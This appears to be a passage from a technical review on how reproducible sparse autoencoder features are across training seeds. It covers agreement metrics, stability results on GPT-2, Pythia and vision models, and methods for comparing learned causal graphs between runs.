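Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well SAE runs agree. (Xiangchen Song is the first author of both this paper and the one on the temporal estimator.) Their measure is PW-MCC, the dictionary MCC between two runs. For two dictionaries of $F$ features with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$,

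$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|\cos\!\big(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. A PW-MCC of 0.80 may mean that every pair has a similarity near 0.80, or that about three quarters of the features are identical and the rest are unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count the features that two training runs share. They match features between the runs twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Several later studies apply the 0.7 threshold only to decoder directions, which is more lenient.

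*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates the probability that a feature from one anchor run reappears in another run. The estimate is the share of other runs that contain a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. For example, a feature with a match in 57 of 95 other runs has an estimated probability of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.05. With two other runs, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a feature whose true probability is 0.8 will match in both 64% of the time.

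Random directions provide a chance level for these scores. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The formula for the noise floor of MCC therefore applies, with $d$ in place of the number of samples. For the best of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16{,}384}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

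The formula slightly overestimates, and the true average is about 0.14. A similarity of 0.7 between random directions is practically impossible at this size.

Chance inflates scores much more in small experiments. In one synthetic test, Song, Muhamed and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE reached 0.63. Two random dictionaries of that size would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE had recovered almost nothing.

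Random directions are also a weak baseline for real activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others. Gerasimov and colleagues used a stronger baseline, training SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of these features could still score well. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when description scores don't.

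### How well SAEs agree on language models

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and two runs shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, two runs shared 42%. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features seem to appear in most runs, and others in almost no run but their own.

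Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but the feature's similarity to its match in the other run was only 0.10. A sensible label such as "appeals" is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the split more precisely, with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. On average, a feature reappeared in another run with a probability of about 0.75. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of these rarely recurring features, which levelled off at about 8%.

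Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. For each type of SAE, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs. This supports their claim that high agreement is attainable, but SAEs tuned for another purpose may agree less. They also found that matched features with similar directions tend to have similar descriptions. A language model rated the descriptions' similarity in meaning at an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58, compared with 1.7 for pairs near chance.

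Results differ on which type of SAE is most stable. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of such an SAE's features appeared in nearly every run, against 52% for TopK at a similar sparsity. The difference may be partly due to the language model and partly to rarely active features, which lowered the average for standard SAEs on Pythia. The L1 SAEs on GPT-2 were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well.

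In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features, $k$, in TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They trained three runs per setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

Unused features explain only part of the collapse. At $k = 256$, 69% of the features never fired, but only about 16% of those that fired often enough to assess were stable. The spark condition may explain some of the remaining instability. It requires any $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 512 dimensions when $k$ exceeds 256, so this setting leaves little room for error.

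Training details can matter just as much. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Without a weight penalty, runs shared fewer than 2% of their features under the strict rule. Even on decoder directions alone, fewer than 10% passed the 0.7 threshold, compared with the 64% that Lim and colleagues found at $k = 64$.

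A penalty on the squared weights raised the strictly shared fraction to about 35% of the surviving features, but about 90% of features died. At $k = 40$, 1,699 survived, so 35% is about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features may only have doubled, even though the percentage rose more than seventeenfold, so papers should report both. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

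The table summarises the main results. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the rules differ.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | similarity of 0.7, encoder and decoder | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | same | 42% shared |
| Song, Muhamed and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.80 |
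| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | mean reappearance probability | 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | decoder match in both other runs | 64%, 56% and 3.4% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | similarity of 0.7, encoder and decoder | under 2%, or 35% with penalty |

These numbers may overstate how robust the features are. Gerasimov and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose (on Pythia) gave every run the same data in the same order. Only the starting weights differed, so features that depend on the order of the data or on chance patterns in the sample could still recur across runs.

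Rare features are generally less stable. In the TopK SAEs of Song, Muhamed and colleagues, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. But frequency only weakly predicts whether a particular feature is stable. When Lim and colleagues ranked features by frequency, a random stable feature came above a random unstable one 61% of the time. Ranking by a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary raised this to 82%, and combining six such statistics raised it to 87%. Unexpectedly, features in crowded regions were more stable. Predicting agreement from these statistics could reduce the need for extra runs, but the predictions have the same limits as evidence of recovery as agreement itself.

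### When the true features are known

Synthetic data show how far agreement and recovery can diverge. Song, Muhamed and colleagues planted features with eight active per sample and trained TopK SAEs that were either too large or too small:

| Planted features | SAE features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the SAE has 80 more features than it needs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues explain that several learned directions can then match one planted feature well, and that different runs end up with different ones. The scores also average over different numbers of pairs, since GT-MCC uses only the 80 learned features that best match the planted ones, while PW-MCC uses all 160. If the useful half agreed at 0.95, agreement of 0.59 in the other half would give a PW-MCC of 0.77. PW-MCC can therefore be low even when some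 of the learned features are well recovered, and the features that recur in many runs are the natural candidates for these.

In the second case, the SAE is too small to represent every feature, so runs can differ in which ones they learn or blend. If two runs each perfectly learn a random 80 of the 800 planted features, each has a GT-MCC of 1, because the score doesn't count the 720 missing features, but the runs share only eight features on average. Their disagreement is evidence that each run is incomplete, even though every feature it found is correct. This matters for language models, which probably have more features than any SAE trained on them.

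Training favors frequent features because they reduce the error more. When Song, Muhamed and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups of unequal frequency, the number of SAE features per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. If the most common group is ten times as frequent as the rarest, it would get about 38 of the 80 SAE features and the rarest would get one or two. Different runs are therefore most likely to agree on common features, even if rare ones are equally real.

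Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship more widely in *Beyond SAEs*, running seven methods on 16 synthetic datasets with 3,072 to 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions. Across methods and datasets, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. They add that agreement alone does not establish recovery. The planted features were active independently of each other, so the data lack the hierarchies and shared topics that could push every run towards the same error. The correlation therefore shows that agreement detects failures that vary from run to run, but gives little evidence about errors that all runs share.

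Their results also show why comparing directions isn't enough. With 3,072 planted features, a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.98 but the activations with a correlation of only 0.86. Keeping the directions fixed and optimising the activations separately for each sample raised the correlation to 0.95, which suggests that the encoder caused much of the error. A lagged graph depends on activations, so the same error would affect it.

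Choi and colleagues then built a method that optimises activations in this way throughout training. On two language models and two vision models, its agreement averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations, compared with about 0.71 and 0.57 for the SAEs. On Pythia-160M, a variant without a penalty on similar features scored slightly higher on both measures, but 3,191 of its 12,288 features were duplicates. Removing them lowered its agreement on directions, so researchers should check for duplicates before treating a high score as progress.

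### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature can also fail to reappear because several sets of directions describe the same activations equally well. For example, two runs may both recover the plane of the Mess3 beliefs but with different axes, so that no single feature in one run matches a feature in the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable features from different runs share a subspace. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 0.6 times the width of the activations, compared with 0.8 for the stable ones. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. But 0.6 times the width is about 460 dimensions, so the shared subspace doesn't narrow down the possible features much.

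To test the explanation, they planted 80 features with random directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain this, because if each run had placed 20 features at random angles in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match above 0.7 in any other run. Many of the learned features probably pointed partly out of the plane or were unused.

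In the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, matched stable features also fired on the same tokens, with a median activation correlation of 0.90 at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. The second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. The stable features therefore correspond to each other across seeds and are not just nearby directions in a shared subspace.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

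Two features may point the same way and fire on similar tokens, but removing them may still change the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li took 2,560 matched pairs from five SAEs. For each pair, the experiment removed one feature, measured the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then separately removed the match and measured $\delta'$. The pair passes if

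$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of held-out images. A match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much just passes.

The pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many features. No pair passed when Li assigned the matches at random or used an SAE with random decoder directions, so the passes aren't due to chance. Only pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 passed, at rates of 59%, 79% and 89% in the three settings.

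A similarity of 0.7 is too low to treat two features as interchangeable in an intervention. At the layer where the edit takes place, the relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ that of the activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. If $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features have identical activation patterns and the best possible ratio. Reaching 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. This simpler calculation predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers could use it to screen pairs before running the rest of the network.

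Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. This raised the number of passes only slightly (from 304 to 345 on layer 6 of DINOv2). Splitting one feature into several therefore explains few of the failures. These pass rates are for vision models and may not hold for language models. Lim and colleagues did not test the features' effects in Pythia-70M, and they note that matching activations don't establish that two features have the same causal role.

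### Comparing the graphs of two runs

Song and colleagues trained their temporal estimator with three seeds, but they don't compare the resulting graphs in the main text. The other studies in this section concern SAEs and similar dictionaries, which have no graph. Extending the comparison between seeds to graphs would test $\hat B$ and $\hat M$ directly.

The experimenter first matches the latents of two runs by their decoder directions and checks that matched latents have similar activations on held-out text. The experimenter then reorders the second run's matrices, corrects any reversed signs and expresses the coefficients in standard deviations, as when scoring a graph against planted edges. The comparison should use the separate lag matrices, not the pooled one.

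Only edges between two shared latents can be compared, and these may be a small minority. If 30% of latents are shared, about 9% of the possible edges connect two shared latents. This rises to 18% when 42% are shared, and to 56% when 75% are shared. The comparison neither confirms nor refutes an edge with an unshared endpoint. Papers should report how many of the strongest edges could be compared, as well as how many of those agreed.

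A latent that only one run recovers can also change the edges between shared latents, because an indirect effect through that latent becomes a direct edge in the run that lacks it. To avoid this mismatch, the experimenter can keep both encoders fixed and re-estimate both graphs using only the shared latents. The new edges may include indirect effects, but they can be compared because both graphs now have the same variables.

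The experimenter can then treat one graph as the reference and compute the F1 of the other, leaving out self-edges. If each graph contains 1% of the possible edges, two unrelated graphs have an expected F1 of about 0.01. Latents that fire often may have larger coefficients in every run, so a stricter baseline shuffles the matching among latents that fire about equally often. The experimenter can also compute plain lagged correlations between the same latents and compare them between runs. If they agree as well as $\hat B$ does, the agreement may come from the text and the shared latents, and it adds no support for the estimator's choice of edges.

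Comparing two runs can help test whether the data determine the directions of instantaneous edges. The reported edges suggest that the estimator may impose an order based on feature numbers, which are arbitrary. If so, and if the numbering is unrelated between runs, two runs should agree on the direction of a shared edge only about half the time. Among 100 independent shared edges, about 50 agreements would suggest that the data don't determine the directions, while 90 would be very unlikely by chance. Two empty estimates of $M$ also agree perfectly, so the number of edges has to be reported with the agreement.

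As with planted graphs, slight mixing of the latents can make two graphs disagree even when PW-MCC is high. Runs that mix the latents differently can also return the same lagged graph, so agreement between graphs is evidence about the variables only if the latents also agree.

When two runs recover the same subspace but different axes, their individual edges can't be compared directly. If the second run's latents in that subspace are $C$ times the first's, its lag matrix is $CBC^{-1}$, where $B$ is the first run's lag matrix. The experimenter can estimate $C$ by regressing the second run's activations on the first's, undo the change of axes and compare the matrices. This tests whether both runs recovered the same dynamics for the group of latents, but it can't show which axes are correct.

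If only the starting weights change, the same quirks of the training text could affect both runs, so at least one pair should train on different documents. The amount of text also matters. Song and colleagues used 50 million tokens. When Lim and colleagues trained on that many, only 15% of the features they could classify as stable or unstable were stable, compared with 76% after a billion. Their SAEs had 8,192 features and were trained on a different language model, so the figure for 3,072 latents in Pythia-160M could be higher. Even so, their result is a reason to check whether the "appeals" and "affirmed" latents exist in the other two runs before checking whether the edge between them does.
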